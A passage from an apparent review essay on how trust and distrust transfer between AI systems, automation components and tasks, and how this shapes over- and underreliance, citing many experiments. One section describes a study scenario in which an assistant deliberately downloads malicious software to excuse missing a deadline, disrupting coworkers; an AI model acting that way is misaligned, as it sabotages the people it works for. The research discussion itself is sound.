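The same assumption can explain why people would start judging human advisers individually sooner than AI advisers. Someone who thinks that AI systems are alike will feel fairly sure what to expect of the next one, so they will need more evidence to change their mind. Suppose the new adviser gets 12 of its first 20 answers right, and accuracies typically vary between advisers by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). The person's expectation should then fall from 86% to about 79% for an AI and from 74% to about 67% for a human. The expectation for the AI is still 19 points above the 60% it scored.

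Judging one AI system by another is reasonable if the two really are similar. Two products built on the same language model may well share strengths and weaknesses, so a user who has tested one has learned a good deal about the other. Government agencies buy algorithms from different contractors or develop their own, so Longoni and colleagues argue that people overestimate how similar these algorithms are. The trust-transfer account is correct only if people make the same kind of mistake about AI systems.

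### Moral judgements about chatbots and assistants

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared the spread of moral judgements in two experiments. Participants read about an assistant at a company with an important deadline. In the harmful version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the download disrupted its coworkers' tasks. In the neutral version, it followed standard procedure and downloaded software it needed for its work.

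The first experiment had 720 participants. The assistant was either a chatbot or a human, and participants also rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. The second experiment had 684 participants. The assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

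| Group | After a neutral act | After a harmful act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 (not significant) |

In the first experiment, blame spread to other assistants whether the wrongdoer was a chatbot or a human. It spread somewhat more among chatbots, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, blame spread from an AI named Ezal to all AIs, but not from a human named Ezal to all humans, a significant difference (p < 0.001). The harmful act also made people feel that the wrongdoer's group deserved less moral concern. That effect was equal for chatbot and human assistants in the first experiment, and larger for AIs than for humans in the second.

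Manoli and colleagues changed three things between the experiments. They named the assistant, widened the group from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and had everyone rate both groups. Any of these changes could have stopped blame from spreading between humans, so the results don't establish that giving the assistant a name led participants to see the human, but not the AI, as an individual.

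Participants' greater experience of people than of AI seems a particularly likely reason for the difference. They had known people all their lives and already thought them fairly likely to behave badly, so one more dishonest assistant gave them little reason to think worse of people in general. They had much less experience of AI, so a single case could reasonably change their minds more. Manoli and colleagues suggest both limited experience and the homogeneity of AI systems as possible reasons, but did not test either.

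The first experiment is a better guide to how people treat advisers, because a patient who meets a new radiologist will probably compare them with other radiologists, not with people in general. Similarly, it is fair to compare a diagnostic AI with other diagnostic AIs. When Manoli and colleagues matched the groups like this, they found no clear difference between AIs and humans. Longoni and colleagues also matched the jobs and did find a difference, but they asked about wrong calculations rather than immoral behaviour, so people may generalise differently about an AI's competence and its morals.

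The scenario may also have been confusing, since chatbots don't usually sabotage their own company to avoid work. The researchers excluded about 18% of the people recruited for each experiment for failing a check that asked whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The remaining participants held the harmful act against other AIs more than they held it against other humans when Ezal was human. But after the act, they rated Ezal as less immoral when it was an AI (5.17) than when it was a human (5.58).

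### Other reasons why failures spread

People may also distrust other AI systems after one makes an error because they believe AI is inflexible and does not learn from its mistakes. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which distrust spread more widely after an AI's error than after a comparable human error, and attributes the difference to this belief.

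The two explanations have different implications for overreliance. If AI systems seem alike, people should generalise from successes as well as failures. Dai and colleagues' explanation, that AI seems unable to learn, would account for the spread of distrust, since a mistake looks permanent. It doesn't predict that trust spreads in the same way, because a success gives no extra reason to trust another system. However, it may not be a complete alternative, because one system's inability to learn is a reason to doubt another only if people already assume that the two have something in common.

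*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied people who used algorithms themselves, rather than people who had only read about a failure. According to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants used several algorithms to make forecasts and sort items into categories, and when one performed badly, they became less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

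Richardson and colleagues explain this by "human-AI collective efficacy", a person's belief in what they and an AI can achieve together. On this explanation, someone who gets poor results with one algorithm may conclude that they are bad at working with algorithms and avoid the next one, even if they don't think all algorithms are alike. Good results could raise their confidence in the same way. But the experiment was about algorithms, so it cannot show whether an incompetent human partner would have put people off other human partners just as much.

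### Whether people individuate AI more slowly

Research by Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson directly challenges the claim that people take longer to judge an AI on its own record. Their work appears in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a European Association of Social Psychology meeting. In six studies with 2,744 participants, people expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's. When an AI and a human improved or declined by the same amount, people changed their impression of the AI more. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants the same information about how much each one's performance varied.

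This makes sense if people think of an AI as a machine that does the same thing every time. To them, an AI's bad report seems like strong evidence of its ability, while a colleague's is only weak evidence because it might be the result of a bad night's sleep.

Longoni and colleagues studied how much AI systems seem to differ from one another, while Schulman and colleagues studied how much one AI seems to vary from one occasion to the next. The two kinds of uniformity have opposite effects on how quickly people revise their expectations. If all AI systems seem alike, people have a firm expectation of a new one and are slow to give it up. But people should correct a mistaken expectation quickly if each AI seems consistent, because a few answers are then enough to reveal its quality.

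The earlier calculation can include both beliefs. Suppose the person thinks that 20 answers from an AI reveal as much as 60 from a human. After the new AI gets 12 of 20 right, the accuracy they expect from it should fall from 86% to about 73%, instead of 79%. That is still above the 67% for the human adviser, but the gap is half as large. An even stronger belief in the AI's consistency would close the gap. The account's claim that people start judging humans as individuals sooner than AIs therefore depends on the relative strength of the two beliefs, and no experiment described here measured both.

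There is also evidence that people do not always treat AI as one category. In four studies with 1,752 participants, described in the same conference programme, Wingen and colleagues found that people perceive language models as having political views and trust a model more when its views seem closer to their own. In one of the studies, greater perceived similarity also made people more willing to rely on a model's recommendations. By contrast, Longoni and colleagues' participants read only about "an algorithm", with no name, maker or personality. Someone who thinks of Gemini as liberal and Grok as conservative can at least distinguish between them by their politics, but may still assume that both are equally good at arithmetic.

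### Whether good experiences spread

Most of this evidence predicts underreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on their own and, after a bad experience, expects the next AI to be right 54% of the time. They will prefer their own judgement whenever they disagree with the AI. If the AI is actually right 70% of the time, they will do worse than if they had followed it.

To show that transferred trust causes overreliance on AI in particular, researchers would need to give people good advice from one AI and then wrong advice from a different AI. Other participants would get the same sequence from two human advisers, and control groups would get advice only from the second adviser. If the account is right, a good first adviser would make people accept more of the second one's mistakes, and this increase would be larger with AI than with humans. None of these researchers ran such an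 experiment, so there is little direct evidence for the most important part of the account.

*Multi-device trust transfer* (Okuoka, Enami and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of whether trust passes between different machines. Earlier researchers had studied trust in a single device or in several devices of the same type. Okuoka and colleagues were interested in places such as construction sites, where people may work with many kinds of autonomous machine. They found that trust in one device can transfer to others, which supports the idea that a good impression can spread between different systems. But they studied transfer between devices, so the result does not show that trust spreads more easily between machines than between people, or that it leads anyone to accept a machine's mistakes.

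People can also generalise from one good result to an AI's other abilities. According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treat an AI's success on a task that humans find difficult as strong evidence that it performs well overall. Schulman and colleagues similarly found that an improvement changed people's impression of an AI more than their impression of a human. Neither study tested whether people extend these judgements from the AI they observed to another company's system.

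Trust spreads between people, though less strongly than distrust. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Roberts in which people who had dealt with a trustworthy person were more likely to trust someone else in a similar situation later. A bad experience reduced trust in the next person about twice as much as a good one increased it. If AI follows the same pattern, using studies of AI failures to estimate how strongly trust spreads after successes will give too high a figure. But a person who gets useful answers from a chatbot every day and hears about a scandal once a year could still end up trusting AI more overall.

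There is some evidence against that possibility. In Fu and Hanaki's experiment in Osaka, students who used ChatGPT more often in daily life did not rely more on its advice about who had written an article. They already knew the system, so trust should have carried over more easily than it would to an unfamiliar AI. However, frequent users may also have seen more of ChatGPT's mistakes, so their experience with it was not necessarily good.

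## When one part of an automated system fails

Algorithmic transference concerns separate algorithms, such as those that two states use to calculate benefits. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had already spent years on a similar question about the parts of a single system. If a car's automatic cruise control fails, for example, the driver may lose trust in it alone or in the car's collision warnings as well.

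Drivers with component-specific trust judge each part of a system separately, while those with system-wide trust have one level of trust for all the parts. Most research on this predates chatbots and involved gauge monitors, simulated drones and simple voice assistants, so it is only indirect evidence about current AI. But in several of the experiments, people used the machines repeatedly and saw them fail, whereas Longoni and colleagues' participants only read about a failure.

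### Gauges with automated aids

Some early results suggested that people trust each part of an automated system separately. In experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. When one subsystem sometimes failed, people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

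Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found the opposite in a busier task. Participants seemed to merge their experience of two automated aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately. The 36 participants tracked a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids were not equally reliable. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, give the reliabilities in this line of work as 100%, 85% or 75%, and add that participants were free to ignore an aid.

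Researchers call the resulting loss of trust in the better aid the "pull-down effect", and it leads to underreliance. But a single estimate of both aids' reliability is also too high for the worse aid, which leads to overreliance. Suppose one aid is always right, another is right 70% of the time, and each makes 100 recommendations, but the operator has time to check only 100. An operator who trusts both aids equally might check 50 from each, wasting the 50 on the perfect aid and accepting about 15 of the faulty aid's 30 mistakes. An operator who judges each aid separately would check all the faulty aid's recommendations and catch all 30 mistakes.

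A faulty aid can be even harder to notice in a larger system. If seven aids are perfect and an eighth is right 70% of the time, their average reliability is 96%, so someone who judged the system as a whole would see little reason to check any of them.

Later experiments used more gauges. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), people monitored four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but how often participants agreed with the aids still suggested largely system-wide trust, so the spread affected reliance as well as trust. In an eight-gauge experiment that Rice and colleagues describe, a single faulty aid also affected trust in the others. The effect was stronger when the aid gave false alarms than when it missed real faults, perhaps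 because false alarms are harder to overlook.

The term "system-wide trust" can exaggerate these results. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) uses it whenever one component's failure affects trust in another, even if people still trust the failed component least. The paper cites an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which people received feedback on every component. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Many operators therefore seem to distinguish only partly between a system's components.

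### Oxygen masks and pilots

None of the gauge experiments used a human in place of an aid. Mehta and Rice (2016), in *System Wide Trust*, tested whether a machine's failure also affects trust in people. They asked 392 people, half from the United States and half from India, to imagine being on a commercial flight. Some read that the automated system for the oxygen masks had failed, while others read about an uneventful flight. All then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat-back screens, and in the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance staff and the airline's chief executive.

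Trust in both the people and the machines fell, and the drop remained significant when Mehta and Rice left out the masks. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) ran the reverse test in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, with 400 people from the same two countries. This time the plane began to descend unexpectedly, and the pilot announced that he had made an error. Trust in both the other staff and the machines fell again.

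The table shows the correlation between reading about a failure and trust in everyone and everything that had not failed. A more negative correlation means a larger drop in trust.

| What failed | Participants | Trust in machines | Trust in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | American | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Oxygen masks | Indian | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| Pilot | American | −0.48 | −0.55 |
| Pilot | Indian | −0.26 | −0.36 |

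Distrust spread somewhat more strongly from machine to machine or from person to person than between the two. But it spread between people about as much as between machines (−0.55 and −0.52 among Americans, −0.36 and −0.35 among Indians). These figures are evidence against the idea that transfer is unique to machines, at least within a single organisation. They do not prove that the two effects are equal, because they come from separate studies and an unplanned descent may be more alarming than a fault in the oxygen masks.

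Some of this spread of distrust may be reasonable. The same mechanics may look after the masks and the landing gear, and the chief executive is responsible for both. The shop owner was in a similar position, because the careless accountant and the next one worked for the same firm. It is harder to see why faulty masks should reflect on the flight attendants.

Emotion may also explain the lower trust, since frightened passengers may simply give everything on the plane a lower rating. Both teams asked participants how the scenario made them feel. These feelings statistically accounted for almost the entire link between the failure and lower trust among Americans, and for much of it among Indians. However, participants reported their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so lower trust could also have caused the bad feelings.

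Rice and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that predict how much distrust spreads from a failed device to others, using a flight scenario with 94 people and a rental-car scenario with 120. In the rental-car scenario, the low-fuel warning came on when the tank was almost full, and participants rated their trust in other devices, such as the cruise control and the brakes. Age, income, education and knowledge of automation did not predict how much trust people lost in the devices that still worked. Only how negatively people said they felt when automation fails predicted this loss, explaining about a fifth of the variation. If negative feelings cause distrust to spread, a machine's success may not spread trust in the same way.

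These participants were all imagining a journey and had no information about how well the other devices worked, so even a weak clue could influence their ratings. People who have watched each part work have better evidence.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. For each room, the students could move a slider themselves or delegate the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice.

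Every assistant worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the automation failed in the living room 40% of the times that students delegated the lights to it, but it still worked perfectly in the other rooms. The assistant announced each success or failure, so students did not have to detect mistakes. They rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 before and after the 48 trials.

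| | Trust before | Trust after | Delegated before | Delegated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice: other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices: other rooms (average) | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, it changed in every room, but it rose by about 20 points in the three reliable ones, which is the opposite of the pull-down effect.

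Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because trust in the reliable rooms changed although their performance had not. But people with a single level of trust for the whole house should have lowered it for every room. A simpler explanation is that the other rooms seemed better by contrast with the bad one. Lopez and colleagues cite earlier work by Ross that found a similar effect.

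They also consider the possibility that the one-voice group was learning to trust the assistant accurately. Three of the rooms never failed, yet students had initially rated their trust in them below 50 out of 100. On this reading, the four-voice group learned too little, since 48 more trials without an error in those rooms did not raise their trust at all. Separate voices may limit transfer, but in this experiment they did not make trust more accurate. Designers would need more evidence before adding voices to help people know which parts of a system to rely on.

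The number of voices had no significant effect on how delegation changed from room to room (p = 0.295). Lopez and colleagues conclude that the voices influenced trust but perhaps had less effect on behaviour, which would be another case in which trust and reliance did not change together. The averages make this less convincing, because students with one voice delegated the reliable rooms much more often in the second stage, while students with four voices did not. Trust followed the same pattern. With 41 students in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on reliance.

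The experiment also provides little evidence about harmful overreliance. Students still delegated the living room lights to the assistant in about a quarter of trials, although they were very confident they could set the lights themselves. But a mistake had no consequences for them, and some may just have been curious whether the assistant would fail again.

### Appearance, experience and workload

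Different voices may work because they make the assistants seem like separate individuals. A different appearance does not seem to be enough. In an experiment by Kluck and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues describe, people identified targets with the help of four drones. Distrust spread from one drone to another even when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Participants could presumably tell the drones apart but still thought of each as just another drone.

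Experienced operators may not need such cues. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 fighter pilots supervised four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

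The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no difference either, but distrust had hardly spread between drones, so these cues had little to prevent. Lyons told Dolan that the scenarios may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences between drones. With only 13 pilots, a moderate drop in trust in the other drones could also have gone undetected, and Lyons called for replication.

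Time spent with a system may also matter. Most of these experiments used students who had an hour or less to learn about the machines. Lopez and colleagues identified only three studies that lasted several days, including Lee and Moray's two, and all three found component-specific trust. Fiske and Neuberg's point that it takes time to judge someone as an individual may therefore apply to machines too. But the longer studies also used different tasks, so their length may not explain the result.

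Workload may also affect how trust spreads. Lopez and colleagues point out that experiments showing system-wide trust often involve time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. Keller and Rice's participants had to track a target while checking their gauges, whereas the students in the smart-home study could work at their own pace. People without time to judge each aid separately may have to rely on a general impression. But the fighter pilots were also busy, so expertise may make up for a lack of time.

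### Teams with several AI agents

Research on teams with several artificial teammates suggests that people differ in how they judge one agent relative to another. In *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST)* (Chung and Yang, 2026), some participants showed assimilation, meaning their trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. Others showed contrast or no bias. Assimilation was more common than contrast.

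This could help explain why earlier results disagree, since the gauge experiments found assimilation and the one-voice smart home produced something more like contrast. It also means an average can be misleading. If half the participants trust a reliable agent 10 points less after another agent fails, and half trust it 10 points more, the average will not change and the group will appear to have component-specific trust. There is a hint of this in Lopez and colleagues' four-voice group, where average trust in the reliable rooms barely moved but the standard deviation of individual ratings rose from about 36 to 41 points.

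Both biases can cause overreliance. Assimilation leads people to trust a poor agent too much because it works alongside a good one, while contrast leads them to trust a mediocre agent too much because it works alongside a worse one.

In a second experiment by the same researchers, *Should I Rely on You or the AI?* (Chung and Yang, 2026), people led teams of humans and agents, and the agents varied in ability and integrity. The leaders' trust in agents fell when the agents showed low ability, and fell more sharply when they showed low integrity. Their trust in humans remained stable, unlike that of the imagined airline passengers, whose distrust of machines spread to people.

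This isn't clear evidence that people judge humans more individually than AI. The leaders said they gave humans a basic level of trust because humans are adaptable, whereas they judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. Trusting someone because humans in general are adaptable is a judgement about a category, so in this respect the leaders relied more on individual records when judging agents than when judging people.

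## How trust carries over between tasks and turns into overreliance

Someone may ask the same chatbot to correct an essay and plan a holiday, although it may be much better at one than the other. Each room in Lopez and colleagues' smart home could have its own voice, but a chatbot usually has the same voice for everything. If good grammar corrections lead someone to expect good travel plans, trust has carried over between tasks within the same system.

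### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested this with 240 American adults and a simulated AI assistant. Each participant did ten rounds of each of three tasks, in random order, which made 7,200 rounds in all. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy for each task:

- **Grammar** (deciding whether a sentence was correct): 30%
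- **Travel** (planning a one-day itinerary): 60%
- **Pictures** (answering questions about a photograph): 90%

In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They chose before seeing the AI's answer, so they could overrely on it only by delegating. Afterwards they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The grammar task had only two possible answers, so an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing. Anyone who kept delegating that task to it after several rounds was overrelying on it.

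Participants who believed the AI was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be 3.0 points more accurate at the start of the next in the main analysis, and 4.3 points more accurate in a simpler one. For a given earlier belief, participants expected about the same accuracy whichever task came next, even though the AI was three times as accurate with pictures as with grammar.

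However, some people may expect a lot from AI in general, so they would finish one task and start the next with high expectations even if they had learned nothing in between. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, a belief 10 points higher predicted a rise of 0.4 points, which was not significant (p = 0.41).

That check probably errs in the opposite direction, because each participant changed tasks only twice. Someone who started the second task in an optimistic mood would tend to end it that way, then start the third at their usual level. This pattern looks like the reverse of carryover and can hide real carryover, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

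The random task order allows a cleaner test, because participants' personalities could not affect which task they had just finished. For every 10 points of accuracy the AI had shown in the previous task, participants' starting belief in the next task was 0.9 points higher (p < 0.001). On average, those who had just seen the AI do well with pictures started about 5 points higher than those who had just seen it do badly with grammar. Some experience therefore carried over between tasks, but the effect was modest.

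Biswas and colleagues regard resetting trust completely between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. Carrying over some trust is reasonable, because participants couldn't know that the experimenters had set the system's accuracy separately for each task, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at another.

The experiment also had no human assistant for comparison. People might expect just as much from a human assistant's travel plans after seeing that assistant correct grammar well. The results are therefore evidence that trust carries over between tasks, but not that it carries over more with AI than with people. The study tested only one AI system, so it doesn't show whether trust would carry over to a different company's AI.

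### Slow learning

Misplaced trust does little harm if people correct it quickly. To measure how quickly they should, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial model, which treats an expectation as if it came from a number of earlier answers. Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time and holds this belief with the weight of 10 observations. This is equivalent to having already seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The user then sees the AI get 5 of its next 10 answers right. By Bayes' rule, the new expectation should be:

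(8 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 65%

Someone who learns at half this rate lowers their expectation of the AI's accuracy only half as much, from 80% to 72.5%. If both users rely on the AI whenever they expect it to be right more than 70% of the time, only the slower learner keeps relying on it.

Suppose the AI continues to get half its answers right. The table shows how long each user would go on relying on it.

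| | Expectation after 10 answers | Answers until expectation falls to 70% | Wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns at the Bayesian rate | 65% | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Learns at half that rate | 72.5% | 20 | 10 |

In this case, a user who learns half as fast relies on the AI four times as long. But slow learning can also cause underreliance. Suppose a user starts out expecting the AI to be right 60% of the time, and gives that expectation the same weight as before. If the AI then gets 9 of 10 answers right, the expectation should rise to 75%. A user who learns at half the rate reaches only 67.5% and keeps rejecting good advice.

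The researchers found that participants changed their beliefs 47% to 52% as much as Bayesian updating would require. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who expects a large change holds their present belief weakly, so the researchers used these answers to calculate how far each participant's belief should move.

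This result may exaggerate how slowly people learn. Many answers to the hypothetical questions were inconsistent, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 changes of belief. Errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs would also tend to make people seem to learn more slowly than they did.

When participants' belief in the AI was 10 points higher, their odds of delegating were about 20% higher. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would then delegate about 55% of the time. A carryover of 3 or 4 points would therefore raise delegation by less than 2 percentage points at the start of a new task. The link may be somewhat stronger than measured, because the ratings were imprecise, but carryover of this size could explain only a small part of overreliance.

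Self-confidence also mattered. With belief in the AI held constant, 10 points more self-confidence lowered the odds of delegating by about 14% (p < 0.001). People may therefore hand a task to an AI because they doubt themselves, even if nothing has made them trust the AI more. The paper's abstract matches this result, but its introduction says that confidence did not predict delegation once the analysis included beliefs about the AI.

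### From trust to accepted mistakes

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied how trust leads people to accept wrong advice. Graduates answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

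The researchers looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across two groups answering science questions and one group of doctors, the correlation with trust ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 for overreliance and from −0.74 to −0.90 for underreliance.

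Srinivasan and Thomason calculated these correlations by pooling all the cases at each level of trust and comparing the overreliance rates across levels. Averaging removes most of the differences between people and problems, so trust would predict a single decision much less well. The correlations may arise because the same person accepts more mistakes when their trust rises, because more trusting people accept more mistakes throughout, or both.

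High trust was sometimes reasonable. In one version of the science task, the AI was right 71% of the time, while participants working alone were right about 67% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 55% of their disagreements. Participants who could not tell which answers were wrong would do slightly better by always accepting the AI's.

The researchers then changed what participants saw when their trust was particularly low or high. They showed doubtful participants reasons in favour of the AI's answer, to encourage them to consider it. They showed very trusting participants reasons why the answer might be wrong, which they call counter-explanations, to make them more careful. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation. Other participants saw no explanation but sometimes had to wait.

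| Trust before the problem | What participants experienced | Result at that level of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Reasons for the AI's answer | Underreliance fell by 13–31% and final accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons why the answer might be wrong | Overreliance fell by 10–23% and final accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Below 5 | A ten-second message that the AI was thinking | No clear improvement |
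| Above 8 | A ten-second wait before the final choice | Overreliance fell and accuracy rose |

The wait gave participants no new information, so counter-explanations may work partly by slowing people down. Explanations were less useful when participants saw them every time. Doctors who always saw reasons for the AI's answer became less accurate. When an overconfident AI's answers always came with counter-explanations, very trusting participants did worse than those who saw none.

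In a further test, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. Half saw explanations chosen according to how much they trusted the model. Very trusting participants in that half accepted 42% of the model's mistakes, compared with 56% in the other half.

These results are promising, but they do not prove that trust caused the mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason varied the response to participants' trust but did not manipulate trust itself. The explanations could also change how much participants trusted the AI on later problems. Someone who still rated their trust at 9 after several counter-explanations may differ from someone who gave the same rating without seeing any, so the comparisons at high trust may not be between similar people. Each group also had only 20 or 30 participants.

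A real assistant would also usually have no measure of its user's trust. The researchers tried to estimate trust from clues such as the AI's recent accuracy, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

One of their smaller checks offers indirect evidence on whether trust carries over between AI systems. People who used AI at least once a week accepted 29.9% of the simulated assistant's mistakes, and people who used it about once a month accepted 28.9%. If good experiences with other AI systems were a major cause of overreliance, the gap should probably have been larger, though frequent use doesn't guarantee good experiences. The finding agrees with Fu and Hanaki's result for frequent users of ChatGPT.

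### What people infer from one answer

People must also decide what an AI's success on one task says about its ability on another. When judging people, they can use difficulty as a guide. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 10%. After seeing one answer, the teacher should revise the chance that the student is strong as follows:

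| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Easy problem solved | 58% |
| Hard problem solved | 86% |
| Easy problem failed | 14% |
| Hard problem failed | 31% |

A success on a hard problem and a failure on an easy one are both highly informative about a person's ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge AI the same way, even when its mistakes don't depend on how hard a problem is for humans. They call this "human projection".

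Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to online participants and to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT solved 82% overall and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. But people who predicted its performance expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They therefore overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they needed its help least.

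In another part of the experiment, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then predicted its performance on another. A success raised their expectations about 8 points more if the problem was 50 points harder, with difficulty measured by the percentage of people who got it wrong. For participants who made predictions about a person instead, the difference was about 10 points. Participants thus drew similar conclusions from human and AI successes, but difficulty helped predict only the human's performance.

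In the trust-transfer account, people overrely on AI because they judge AI systems less individually than they judge people. Dreyfuss and Raux instead describe people who overrely on AI because they judge it much as they would judge a person. Both mistakes can lead someone to trust an AI too much on a new task, but teaching people that AI systems differ from one another would correct only the first.

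To test whether these beliefs lead to bad decisions, the researchers had 117 people delegate 60 mathematics problems. For each problem, participants chose a human or an AI, then learned whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

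For half the participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers; for the rest, it was a plain "black box". At the end, participants chose who would do a final set of each kind of problem. Of those with the humanlike AI, 34% gave it both sets, compared with 15% of those with the black box (p = 0.016). The best policy was chosen by 55% of the humanlike AI group and 73% of the black box group.

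People who delegated every problem to the AI overrelied on it for the easy ones, which humans solved more often, even after 60 rounds of feedback. These choices are stronger evidence than survey answers. Good results on hard problems may have led people to delegate the easy ones too. However, the AI's name and typing effect might also have made people like it more, and so choose it more often, without changing how they judged difficulty. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

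Human projection can also cause underreliance. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. All the mistaken answers were equally useless, but some of the mistakes were easier to understand. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

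In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that when training a model, developers could consider which mistakes damage trust most. This could stop people from abandoning a good chatbot over one odd answer, but it could also increase overreliance. If developers removed the mistakes that make people suspicious and left the plausible ones, users would trust the chatbot more than its improved accuracy justified.

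### Which answers change people's minds

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about a language model's ability between very different subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tests of subjects such as law, literature and logic.

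For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to affect what they expected in arithmetic. People therefore don't carry one level of trust across all tasks. This is also some reason to think that part of the carryover in Biswas and colleagues' experiment came from participants' general optimism about AI. But the two findings are compatible, because ten rounds with an assistant are stronger evidence of its ability than a single answer.

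People changed their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, a tendency that should limit overreliance. In a statistical model the researchers trained on the judgements, the average chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Even so, a more capable AI can lead to more mistakes if people use it for tasks it does badly. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for that, so all its answers are right. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler, single-variable calculus. Its user sees that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, so a third of its answers are wrong.

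Vafa and colleagues then compared eight real models. People's expectations fitted GPT-4 best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when wrong answers mattered far more, as they might in medicine. They concluded that larger models can create false confidence.

However, the difference was very small. In the strictest comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.379, while the top scorer, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. These scores depend almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and they mean that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions and Alpaca about 61%. The expectations also came from the researchers' statistical model rather than from people who had used either system. The result is a reason to measure overconfidence separately from accuracy, but it is weak evidence that people rely on better models more dangerously. All eight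 models are also far behind current AI.

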